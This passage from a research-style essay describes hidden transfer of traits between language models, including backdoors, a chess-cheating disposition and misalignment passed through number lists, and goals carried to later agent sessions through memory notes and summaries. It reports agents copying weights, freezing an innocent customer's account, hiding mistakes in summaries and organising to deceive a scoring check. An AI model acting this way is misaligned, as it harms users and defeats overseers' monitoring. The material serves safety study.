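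Merging failed badly when the parents had learned opposite ways of answering the same questions. Gilestro calls each way of answering a *convention*. With small image classifiers, increasing the share of conflicting labels reduced the merged model's accuracy from 97 to 3 per cent. With language models trained to sort ambiguous lists in opposite directions, the merged model scored between 2 and 16 per cent, while each parent scored 23 to 25 per cent. Long training on different tasks did not cause this loss of accuracy. A parent that refuses a request and one that complies with it also have conflicting conventions, and no merged model can do both.

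Asking two models the same questions before merging them, and counting how often they disagree, helps predict how much accuracy the merge will lose. Across 39 pairs, disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with the accuracy lost, while similarity between the two models' weight changes had almost no correlation with it.

Gilestro also followed three lines of language models for six generations, with each line learning one new skill per generation. Lines that always merged with a contemporary fell to 27 per cent accuracy, while lines that never merged reached 80 per cent. Lines that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 66 per cent, and lines that could reject a harmful merge reached 79 per cent. Gilestro had predicted that this last group would reject more merges when a partner had fewer new skills to offer, but rejections rose over the generations regardless.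 Teaching the skills with conflicting conventions earlier or later had little effect on when the lines that always merged began to collapse.

His evidence comes from three kinds of system, and the experiments on language models concern merging rather than repeated training on output.

| Result | Simulation | Small networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity falls when models learn from models | Matches the formula to within 0.5% | Falls faster or slower than predicted | Gilestro relies on earlier work |
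| Real data limit the loss | Supports the count rule | Real data helped in every case | Gilestro relies on earlier work |
| Averaging parents' output dilutes rare items | Yes | No test | Only an analogy, from averaged weights |
| Merged specialists can beat their parents | Yes | Yes | Yes, on easy tasks |
| Conflict spoils merges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant merging causes collapse over generations | No test | No test | Yes, with one base model |

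Another simulation is relevant to laboratories that use models to judge other models. When members of a population earned their scores by agreeing with one another instead of by being right, they converged on a confident but wrong consensus. Gilestro points out that this result is built into the scoring rule.

### Whether a goal behaves like an item

Gilestro's definition of an item includes ways of behaving, so it fits a narrow disposition fairly well. Researchers could ask every generation the same question about replacement and treat "helps" and "delays" as two items. The formulas would then describe how the share of "delays" answers changes by chance.

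A goal is harder to treat this way because it affects many different answers. The assistant's concern for its own operation might appear in a budget review, a maintenance plan and a comparison of suppliers. Losing one of these examples need not weaken the goal, because the student may learn the same tendency from the others. A student may also develop a broad disposition from narrow examples, as in emergent misalignment, whereas items in the simulation cannot produce one another. Both points suggest that a goal could survive, or appear, when the formulas predict its loss.

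The model also assumes that an item does not affect its own chance of being copied. A developer who selects the most helpful answers for training breaks this assumption, and so would a teacher that wrote about its goal more often than the questions required. Selection would then matter as well as drift, and could easily outweigh it.

If items cannot stand for goals, one cannot use $(1-1/n)^t$ to predict how long a goal will last, or $1/p$ to decide how many examples would preserve it. Rarely displayed behaviour would still be at greater risk of being lost in sampled text, and conflicting conventions would still spoil merges.

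The count rule needs care even for behaviour that does resemble an item, such as refusal. Gilestro links the rule to a finding that about 250 documents can plant a rare behaviour in models of very different sizes. If one in 10,000 of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained a refusal, there would be about 15,000 refusals, which should be plenty by that standard. But a planted behaviour typically has its own trigger, and no other document teaches a different response to it. Refusals compete with every example of compliance with a similar request. This is probably why 1,000 safety examples did so little to restore GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in Qi and colleagues' work.

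## Hidden transfer through unrelated data

A developer who trains a model on another model's text can usually read that text first and remove anything that shows an unwanted disposition. This filtering may fail if the disposition passes through unrelated text. Suppose an assistant that values its own continued operation writes only lists of numbers, and a developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of its base model on them. If the new model also began finding reasons to delay its replacement, nobody could have predicted this by reading the lists.

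Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this kind of transfer in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), for simpler traits that they had planted on purpose. A peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

### The owl experiment

The main experiment had five steps:

1. **Teacher.** A system prompt told a model, GPT-4.1 in the best-known case, that it loved owls.
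2. **Numbers.** The researchers asked this teacher to continue lists of numbers, which gave them completions such as "285, 574, 384".
3. **Filter.** They discarded every completion that did not match a strict format, so only numbers and separators remained.
4. **Student.** They fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt about owls.
5. **Test.** They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

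They compared this student with the original model and with a neutral student, trained on numbers the same model wrote without the owl prompt. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite, a transfer effect of about 48 percentage points.

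To check whether the filter had missed something, Cloud and colleagues read many of the completions and asked other language models to look for the trait in them, but neither the researchers nor the models could find it reliably. They also got the same effect when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

Misalignment, a more worrying trait, also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, as in the work on emergent misalignment. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student trained on them still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with reasoning that looked harmless. Students trained on these solutions became misaligned, while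 students trained on reasoning from aligned teachers did not.

The transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, and most pairs of different GPT models failed too. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think probably started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through its training. The failures suggest that the numbers didn't contain an ordinary hint about owls, since any competent model should have been able to learn from one.

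Van der Weijden and colleagues point out that OpenAI has withdrawn fine-tuning for GPT-4.1, so other researchers can no longer repeat the experiments on that model exactly. Later work therefore relies mainly on open models, where the effect is much less consistent.

### A theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting model matters. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which changes a model's weights in small steps. They showed that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did, one sufficiently small step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs the developer chooses.

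A short calculation shows why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \varepsilon u$, where $u$ is the direction in which training moved them and $\varepsilon$ is small. For an input $x$, let the matrix $J(x)$ record how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J(x)u$. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

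$$s = \eta\,\varepsilon\; E_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,u\right]$$

where $E_x$ is the average over the training inputs. To see whether this step agrees with the teacher's change, take the product of the two directions:

$$u \cdot s = \eta\,\varepsilon\; E_x\!\left[\lVert J(x)\,u \rVert^2\right] \ge 0$$

An average of squares cannot be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction. The product is zero only if the teacher's change did not affect its outputs on any training input. If the teacher acquired its preference for owls in one small step of gradient descent, $u$ is also the direction that increases that preference fastest. The student's step must then increase the preference too, or leave it unchanged.

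An invented model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Its number score is $a$ and its owl score is $a + b$, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights to 0.1, which gives it a number score of 0.1 and an owl score of 0.2. A student with the same starting weights trains only to match the teacher's number score and closes half the gap, so its $a$ becomes 0.05. Its owl score also rises to 0.05, although nobody trained it on owls. In an unrelated model whose owl score is $b - a$, the same training would lower the owl score.

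The theorem applies only when the teacher and student start from identical weights, the teacher changes slightly, and the student takes a single small step. Real fine-tuning takes hundreds of steps. The student must also learn from a fair sample of the teacher's answers, and filtering the answers makes the sample unrepresentative. The owl teacher fits the assumptions least well, because it acquired its trait from a prompt and its weights never changed.

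The researchers also demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had one output for each of the ten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits in the usual way. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs, on images that were not handwritten digits. It still learned to recognise handwritten digits.

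All the outputs depend on the same inner layers, so learning digits also changed the teacher's extra outputs. To match them, the student had to change its inner layers in a similar way. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), Kitkana and Arora followed this kind of network over many training steps. They attribute the transfer to the student's steps staying aligned with the teacher's direction. The theorem guarantees this alignment only for the first step.

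### The steering-vector explanation

In June 2026 two groups proposed different accounts of what happens in language models. One involves *steering vectors*, fixed lists of numbers that can push a model towards some behaviour when added to its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a system prompt about owls acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector.

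They measured the teacher's vector as the average difference that the prompt makes:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = E_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

Here $h$ stands for the model's activations on input $x$. The student's vector, $v_{\text{student}}$, is the average change in activations that fine-tuning produces.

This account explains how meaningless data can pass on a trait. Adding the owl vector makes the model talk about owls and also favour certain numbers, for reasons specific to its weights. The filter removes the talk of owls but leaves the pattern of numbers. The easiest way for a related student to reproduce that pattern may be to learn the vector, which would also give it the love of owls.

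Blank and colleagues tested several predictions, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student's vector points the same way as the teacher's | Compare the two during training | Similarity rose steadily, but stayed near 0.1 for students of neutral teachers |
| The vector causes the student's preference | Add it to the original model, or undo it in the student | Adding it raised the preference, and undoing it removed over half of the effect |
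| The numbers depend on the teacher's vector | Remove the vector while the prompted teacher writes | Almost nothing transferred |
| Traits that the vector cannot produce do not transfer | Compare steering and transfer for 16 animals | Correlation of 0.75, and none of the four animals that failed to steer the model transferred |
| The vector does not suit another model's numbers | Use each model's vector to predict the other's text | OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict |

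The third result is especially strong evidence because the teacher still had its owl prompt. But the vector doesn't account for everything the student learned, and the results were less clear when the researchers trained Qwen for ten passes through the data instead of two.

### The claim that LoRA causes the effect

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on fine-tuning the student with LoRA, the usual method, which trains a low-rank adapter instead of the full weights. The preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weaker above and below those ranks, and none occurred with full fine-tuning.

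Like Vo and colleagues in their work with owls, they also found that the student's preference depends on context. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9 per cent when the system prompt was empty. In other tests, the researchers switched the LoRA weights on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in that prompt. This produced most of the preference for cats and eagles.

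The two explanations are mostly compatible. Blank and colleagues describe what the student learns, and Nief and colleagues describe the conditions under which it learns it. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in the three models they tested. Nief and colleagues found that a single main direction in the LoRA weights produced most of the effect at ranks below 64. This is roughly what one would expect if the student had learned one vector.

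They disagree more about context. If the student added a vector to everything, the vector would affect its answers under any system prompt. But Nief and colleagues produced the preference in the original model, under a different system prompt, by copying in activations from a student. The student seems to learn something like a vector but to add it mainly when the context resembles its training. Blank and colleagues measured the vector on the training prompts, so they would have found it whether the student added it everywhere or mainly in contexts like those.

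Later work suggests that "artefact" is too strong a word. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank. Transfer then fell steadily as the rank rose, with no peak in the middle. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with rank-1 LoRA named cats 87 per cent of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. For each rank, they reported the result at the step size that gave the strongest preference, so 87 per cent is a best case.

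Methods other than LoRA can also produce the effect. A rank-256 student had barely acquired the preference, but when Feng and colleagues added a penalty for large weight changes, it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student, or more so. More unique examples also strengthened transfer, but repeating a small dataset did not. These are all forms of *regularisation*, which limits how freely a model can fit its training data. Feng and colleagues suggest that a restricted student has to find a simple way to predict the numbers, and that a general shift towards cats may be simpler than learning many separate number patterns.

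Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small model. They used plain gradient descent, whereas Blank and colleagues had found transfer only with a method that adjusts the step size for each weight. Full fine-tuning therefore reduces hidden transfer but does not always prevent it. Low-rank adapters and large datasets are common in practice, and both make transfer more likely.

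### Text with a meaning of its own

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested ordinary sentences instead of number lists, which are an unusual kind of training data. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A second model scored how well each paraphrase preserved the meaning, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They then trained a student on 10,000 paraphrases and compared it with a student of a neutral teacher.

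| Teacher's animal | Change in preference, unrelated sentences | Change in preference, sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points, not significant | No test |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | No test |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | No test |

In the last column, the teacher paraphrased sentences that attacked its favourite animal, such as ones calling dolphins vicious bullies. The student still came to prefer dolphins. When a neutral teacher paraphrased the same sentences, the student's preference rose only from 31.8 to 34.4 per cent, which could be chance, so frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the result. The teacher that favoured dolphins softened or reversed the criticism in only 7 (0.3 per cent) of the paraphrases checked.

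The paraphrases show that a developer can't block a hidden preference just by training on text that argues against it. They are weaker evidence of how common the effect is, because it was large for only two of five animals. Paraphrasing also doesn't require a model to express an opinion, so other text might counteract the preference more strongly.

### Transfer to related traits

A student can also acquire a trait that resembles its teacher's but is not the same. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal from a list of 30 and measured how the student's probability of naming each item on the list changed. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, they calculated

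$$SL(z, z') = E_q\!\left[\ln \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}\right]$$

where $q$ is a question about the student's favourite. A teacher that loved emerald, for example, could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than "emerald".

The teacher's own trait gained more than any other answer in 24.7 per cent of 900 cases. A random ranking of 30 answers would put it first only 3.3 per cent of the time. In over half of the cases, an answer from the same group as the teacher's trait, such as another shade of red, gained more than the trait did.

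The related answers pulled ahead only after some training. When the teacher loved vermilion, four shades of red gained about equally in the first 50 training steps. By the end, the probability of "red" had risen by a factor of about 54,000 and that of "vermilion" by about 1.2. The first factor is so large partly because the probability of a rare answer has a lot of room to grow, and neither factor measures how often the student gave the answer.

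An auditor who tests only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss a transfer. Asking students for their favourite animal can also fail to reveal one. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet brought up the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. The preference can also affect output other than text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that an image generator drew the animal more often when it used such a student to read its prompts.

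### Skills, backdoors and cheating

Animal preferences are easy to produce with a short prompt. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden transfer also works for behaviour that is harder to describe. They planted four kinds of behaviour in teachers built on recent Qwen models and removed related material from the training data.

| Behaviour | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
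|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a phrase | Answers to everyday instructions | 95.2% correct | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Imitating a random mathematical function | Lists of words and everyday answers | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a female name | Numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with a male name or no name |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Numbers | Nearly every game | 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

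The figures for the random function are the share of variation explained, so 1 would be perfect.

The French behaviour is a harmless example of a backdoor. The student acquired both the habit and its trigger, although its training data contained neither names nor French. It also showed the behaviour in 20.2 per cent of prompts with female names that the teacher had never trained on. A developer who tested this student only with male names would have missed the behaviour.

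The chess result is closest to a disposition that matters for safety. The student played against a program that it could beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. Students of the cheating teacher won 43.2 per cent of their games. Students of teachers without the cheating disposition tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent. The researchers measured each student on only 64 games, but three separately trained students gave similar results (50.0, 62.5 and 62.5 per cent).

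These experiments used conditions that favour transfer. The students in the chess, main French and random-function experiments learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, not just from its text. With sampled text alone, the random function did not transfer, though the student learned to answer in the right format. The backdoor did transfer through text, but the student needed about 3.4 million examples before it first answered a female name in French. In the main French experiment, the researchers also kept only the half of the teacher's answers that were most characteristic of it. The results show that such transfer is possible, but the researchers make no claim about how often it happens in commercial training.

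The steering-vector account also has a limit, because one vector at one layer could not reproduce everything that passed to the students. Dubiński and colleagues found no system prompt that reproduced the students' skill at counting letters or imitating the random function. They then trained a steering vector directly on each task. On the random function, the vector scored 0.39, about the same as the student. On inputs that lay between the training examples, the vector's score fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29.

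In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Hadley and Gultepe trained only a steering vector on a teacher's numbers, leaving the student's weights alone. This produced the trait when the teacher itself had a steering vector, but not when it had a prompt instead. Blank and colleagues' vector therefore seems to be a good summary of how simple preferences change a student, but it probably isn't everything the student learns.

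### How closely teacher and student must be related

Several later results support the original finding that the teacher and student must share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, a model from another family, on the Qwen letter-counting teacher's answers. It scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent after training on a neutral teacher's answers. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9 per cent.

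Other results seem to contradict the rule. Andrew Draganov and colleagues reported *phantom transfer*, in which preferences for things such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom passed between model families. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the teacher answered everyday instructions, and Draganov's team then removed answers that referred to the favoured thing, using both a word filter and a language model that had been told what to look for.

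This text probably carried hints of the preference. Someone who loves Britain might recommend tea on a wet afternoon without mentioning the country, and thousands of such answers could teach any model the preference. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators could often identify the preference by reading the data, and that their own results fit this explanation. Phantom transfer is better understood as ordinary distillation with faint clues. It is still a practical problem, because the clues got past a careful filter and using a student model with a different ancestry from the teacher's did not prevent the transfer.

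Number lists can convey much less meaning. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between models with different base models, and cite a few similar cases from Simon Schrodi and colleagues. Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic test, using small base models with public training histories. Some began pre-training from the same random weights, and some were trained on the same data in the same order. The researchers trained many students under different settings and counted those whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than any neutral student's.

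| Teacher and student | Students above every neutral student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different random start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

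The effect between unrelated models is real but usually small. In the fourth row, 5,010 students exceeded every neutral student, whereas chance would rarely have produced more than 586. The medians cover only students that passed this mark, so the typical gain was smaller still. A few unrelated pairs showed much larger gains, up to 61.1 points.

Starting from the same random initialization helped transfer considerably between Pythia models. It made no clear difference for OLMo models trained on different data, where 37 per cent of students passed the threshold with or without it. Some models were good teachers but poor students, so swapping the two roles could change the result a great deal.

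Even these numbers may have carried some meaning that both models shared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only its overall frequencies, such as how often it wrote each number first. In students built on the same Pythia model, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained, compared with only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. If two unrelated models learned similar associations between numbers and animals from human writing, these frequencies could carry information about the trait to both. Nobody has shown that this explains the transfer between families, but it would be consistent with the theorem, which establishes that common weights are enough for transfer but not that they are necessary.

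In the *Nature* abstract, the condition for transfer is that the teacher and student have the same "or behaviourally matched" base models. Transfer probably depends on the two models having similar internal organisation, so that a change which produces the teacher's numbers in one also produces the teacher's trait in the other. Common ancestry is the usual reason for such a match, and by far the most reliable.

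### Why this differs from an ordinary infection

Hidden transfer depends strongly on how closely the models are related, unlike a respiratory virus, which can usually infect a child's classmates as easily as its siblings. The same number lists could change a model from the teacher's family but leave an unrelated model almost unaffected. In the count of carriers, the chance $h$ that a contact passes on the disposition would be high within the family and close to zero outside it.

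A teacher and student can be related like siblings, without one descending from the other. In the owl experiment, both were copies of one model, and the disposition passed between them only through data. Families of related models can also be large, as the trees that Laufer and colleagues mapped show. It is not well established how far two descendants can diverge before the transfer stops, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, if they do come from one checkpoint, remained close enough for it after separate training.

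Number lists also do not multiply inside a model the way a virus multiplies inside its host, which is why a small dose of a virus can be enough. The student acquires only as much as its training teaches it, and this takes thousands of examples or, for the French backdoor learned from text, millions. A developer must also run the training, so an agent could not pass on a disposition this way merely by sending another agent a few numbers.

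A developer can lower the risk by choosing a teacher from a different model family than the student. This would have prevented most of the transfer that Cloud and colleagues measured. It would not stop preferences that pass through faint clues in ordinary text, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a small hidden effect could remain.

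## Shared memory and files

Copying, fine-tuning, distillation and hidden transfer all work through the receiver's weights, so someone has to copy or train a model before a goal or disposition can pass. Stored notes require neither step, because an agent can write a note during an ordinary task and that note can change what another session does an hour later.

### How a note reaches a later session

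In the systems that Das and colleagues built, the agent used a tool to write notes to its memory, and the software loaded them into the next session alongside the user's new request. Only the notes carried over, and the new session could have a different task, different permissions and even a different model.

A file can do the same job, but less reliably. If an agent saves one on a machine that later sessions also use, a later agent still has to find and open it. Several agents can also share one store. In some systems, one model plans the work, another carries it out and a third checks it, and all three read the same growing record. An entry in that record may repeat an idea that another agent raised in conversation.

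An agent that reads a note gets the author's conclusion, often without the reasons for it, and so can end up acting on an attitude it doesn't share. In one of Das and colleagues' scenarios, the first agent managed a team's queue of proposed code changes, and its system prompt gave it a strong dislike of out-of-date lists. In its note, it presented closing inactive items as the team's settled practice, although no project document set such a rule. The next agent's prompt contained no such dislike, but the agent had the practice in its memory, and following it meant closing a change that a colleague had put on hold while he was away, which destroyed his unfinished work.

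An agent can also follow a note when the reason for it no longer applies. In another scenario, a rule banned peanuts at any meeting an executive assistant attended. Because of this rule, a later agent refused her written order for a customer's meal, even though she wasn't going to be there.

### Planting a goal in one session and testing the next

Das and colleagues tested whether an agent that cannot yet act on a goal will pass it to a later agent that can. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two sessions. In the first session, a system prompt gave the agent a misaligned goal, or values that might lead to one, but the agent could not act on that goal, usually because it lacked a tool or a permission. In the second session, the action was possible, but the agent had an ordinary system prompt and an unrelated task. Stored notes were its only link to the first agent.

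One scenario takes place at a bank's fraud desk. The first agent's prompt makes it anxious that money will disappear while somebody investigates. It is writing documentation and has no tools for freezing accounts, so it can only leave a rule that later shifts should freeze and report any account matching a certain pattern, without opening the customer's file. The second agent then handles a customer who matches the pattern because she has moved to Lisbon, as her file shows. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in both sessions, the second agent froze her account and reported her as a fraudster in 7 of 8 runs. In the neutral control, where the first agent had its ordinary prompt, the second agent did so in none of 8 runs, and instead investigated and cleared her.

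A run counted as a success only if the first agent wrote the goal into memory and the second agent then took the specified action. Software could detect the action. A language model judged the notes by comparing each one with notes from an agent that had no planted goal. Its judgments matched a human's on all 24 notes the researchers checked. The researchers also discarded runs in which an agent's private reasoning showed that it suspected a test.

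The study covered 11 models from six companies, with eight runs for each combination of model, scenario and type of prompt. The pooled results leave out Claude Fable 5 because its provider's safety filter blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios. All figures below are shares of runs.

| | Prompt states the goal | Prompt gives only values |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models together | 58% | 18% |
| Lowest model | 21% (Claude Opus 5) | 4% (Mistral Medium) |
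| Highest model | 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Ten harmful scenarios | 48% | 14% |
| Ten undesirable scenarios | 68% | 22% |

The harmful scenarios involve actions that are dangerous in almost any context, such as an agent copying its own weights outside the operator's network. The undesirable scenarios involve actions that are wrong in their particular setting, such as softening an angry email the user wanted sent word for word. In the neutral control, no model pursued the misaligned goal in any scenario.

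The values-only result is more informative because the first agent had to work out a goal for itself and decide to leave it for later. A judge rejected any prompt that told the agent to pursue the goal or save it in memory. Some prompts still helped, though, such as the one for the coding agent with an impossible task, which described a character who habitually keeps notes.

Das and colleagues also count the combinations of model and scenario in which at least one of the eight runs succeeded. With the goal stated, 164 of 200 combinations (82 per cent) met this test. This is higher than the 58 per cent of runs that succeeded because a combination needs only one success to count. Even with a 10 per cent chance of success per run, a combination would have a 57 per cent chance of at least one success in eight runs. The share of runs is therefore a better guide to how reliably a goal passes, though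 the count of combinations shows where it can pass.

Neither figure estimates how often goals pass in ordinary use. For each combination, an automated search revised the planted prompt and stopped once a version succeeded in at least half of its trials, so a pooled rate of 58 per cent partly reflects the stopping rule. The differences between models are also hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean that a model resists such goals or that the search did not find a prompt that worked on it.

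The type of store strongly affects how often a goal passes to a later agent. In one test, Das and colleagues removed the memory tool and left only the file system. The first agent still wrote its goal to a file in 74 per cent of sessions, but a later agent acted on it in only 11 per cent of runs, mainly because later agents often did not find and open the file. When memory was available, the rate for the same 156 combinations was 71 per cent. Screening notes before storage also reduced transmission, but neither measure stopped it.

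### Later sessions and other models

In ordinary use, many other sessions may come between the one that writes a note and the one that can act on it. Das and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and scenario with up to 100 unrelated sessions in between. After every ten sessions, they ran the second agent eight times to see whether the note still worked.

In eight of the ten combinations, the intervening sessions added many notes of their own. In five of those eight, the goal still led to action at close to the maximum rate after 100 sessions. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, this was true even with about 58 kilobytes (roughly 10,000 words) of unrelated notes in memory.

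The other three goals faded:

- **Gemini 3.1 Pro** had a note about copying its weights to an outside machine. The eleventh intervening session added a warning that the note was malicious.
- **Claude Haiku 4.5** had a note about decrypting a set of clients' keys. The first intervening session checked the instruction against its surroundings and marked it as inconsistent or planted.
- **GPT-5 Mini** had a note about deleting the only off-site backup. No session rejected it, but the second agent acted on it less often as unrelated notes accumulated.

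These were the three most harmful goals in this experiment. Each intervening session gives a model another chance to detect a harmful note, which may explain why these goals faded. But each also involved a different model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the goal from that of the model.

The researchers also changed the model between sessions, as an operator does when giving a new model its predecessor's memory, which resembles inheritance. Let $w$ be the chance that the first agent writes an effective note and $o$ the chance that the second agent obeys it. The chance that the goal passes and leads to action is then

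$$r = w \cdot o.$$

A model that both writes and reads the notes can have a low $r$ simply because it seldom writes the note. In the scenario about copying weights, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 1 of 8 runs with its own notes, but in 5 of 8 with notes written by GPT-5 Mini. In the scenario about the colleague's code, its rate rose from 2 of 8 with its own notes to 8 of 8 with notes written by Gemini 3.6 Flash. In most such cases, the second model followed the note almost every time when the researchers wrote it into memory themselves, so its low rate with its own notes came mainly from $w$.

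With only eight runs on each side, a difference as large as 1 against 5 would appear by chance about 12 per cent of the time, and one as large as 2 against 8 less than 1 per cent of the time. Both differences come from 12 cases in which another model's notes worked better than the second model's own, so they are not typical. For half of the pairs of models, the first model's notes were at least as effective after the reader changed.

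An operator who tests a new model only with notes the model wrote itself could underestimate the risk. A safer test would use the memory the new model will receive.

### What summarising changes

Intervening sessions in this experiment could add notes but not delete them. In many real systems, however, when a record grows too long, the software has a model summarise it and continues from the summary.

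Summarising can turn a single decision into a general rule. Suppose the assistant that values its own continued operation delays its replacement until Friday because a customer has a demonstration on Thursday. A summary might keep "replacement postponed to protect users" and leave out the customer and the date. In a later session, the assistant would then have a reason to postpone its replacement at any time.

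A summary can also pass on an attitude after removing the words that expressed it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested this with hostility in simulated online discussions. They ran two versions of a discussion from each of 200 starting points. The versions differed only in the system prompt of the first agent to reply, which made it hostile in one and constructive in the other. The later agents had the same neutral prompt in both. In the memory tests, each later agent read the message it was answering and a running summary of the discussion.

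An automated classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for overtly toxic text. Wang and colleagues then looked only at summaries below the threshold, which a monitor would have accepted, and compared the replies that followed them:

$$G = E[\text{tox}(\text{reply}) \mid \text{tox}(M) < 0.5,\ \text{hostile}] - E[\text{tox}(\text{reply}) \mid \text{tox}(M) < 0.5,\ \text{neutral}]$$

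Here $M$ is the summary, "hostile" and "neutral" are the two versions of the discussion, and $E$ is an average. $G$ is the transfer effect for summaries that look harmless, and it was positive. A summary might contain no insults and report only that the discussion had become heated, yet the agents that read it wrote more toxic replies than agents in the neutral version. When agents read the full transcript, the hostility passed to them more openly.

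The influence might not all have come through the summary, because $G$ doesn't account for the toxicity of the message the agent was answering. But Wang and colleagues found that removing toxic text before summarising greatly reduced the gap, while cleaning only the finished summary could leave it in place. They demonstrated the effect with GPT-4o mini, an old model, and hostility is a tone rather than a goal. Still, an auditor who searches summaries for a disposition's original wording could miss the disposition.

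Summaries can also contain content that was not in the record. Das and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI that its models wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries of their own work, including instructions to conceal mistakes. They also cite a UK AI Security Institute report of misaligned goals that persisted through repeated summaries during a cybersecurity test. They regard these cases as growing evidence that agents pass goals to their later sessions in practice.

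### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI left notes for one another, although no researcher had planted a goal in them. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI intends agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its tests, but these agents could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Some realised they could store text there for others to read.

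Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined the records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model repository.

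The agents mostly exchanged information. Wijk and colleagues classed about 37,000 messages as information or ideas, about 19,000 as questions or requests, and fewer than 4,000 as coordination. The clearest handover came about ten hours after the board began, when a new agent asked for the notes of the agent that had started it. The new agent had the same task but a much larger computing budget. It received a file of findings and unfinished projects, and used them to skip a check its predecessor had already made.

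The predecessor also mistakenly told the new agent that the scoring system would examine how an agent had obtained its answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check. The new agent then organised hundreds of other agents, largely to find ways of deceiving the supposed check. The notes were probably not the only source of this belief, because agents had also got it from a published paper about ExploitGym.

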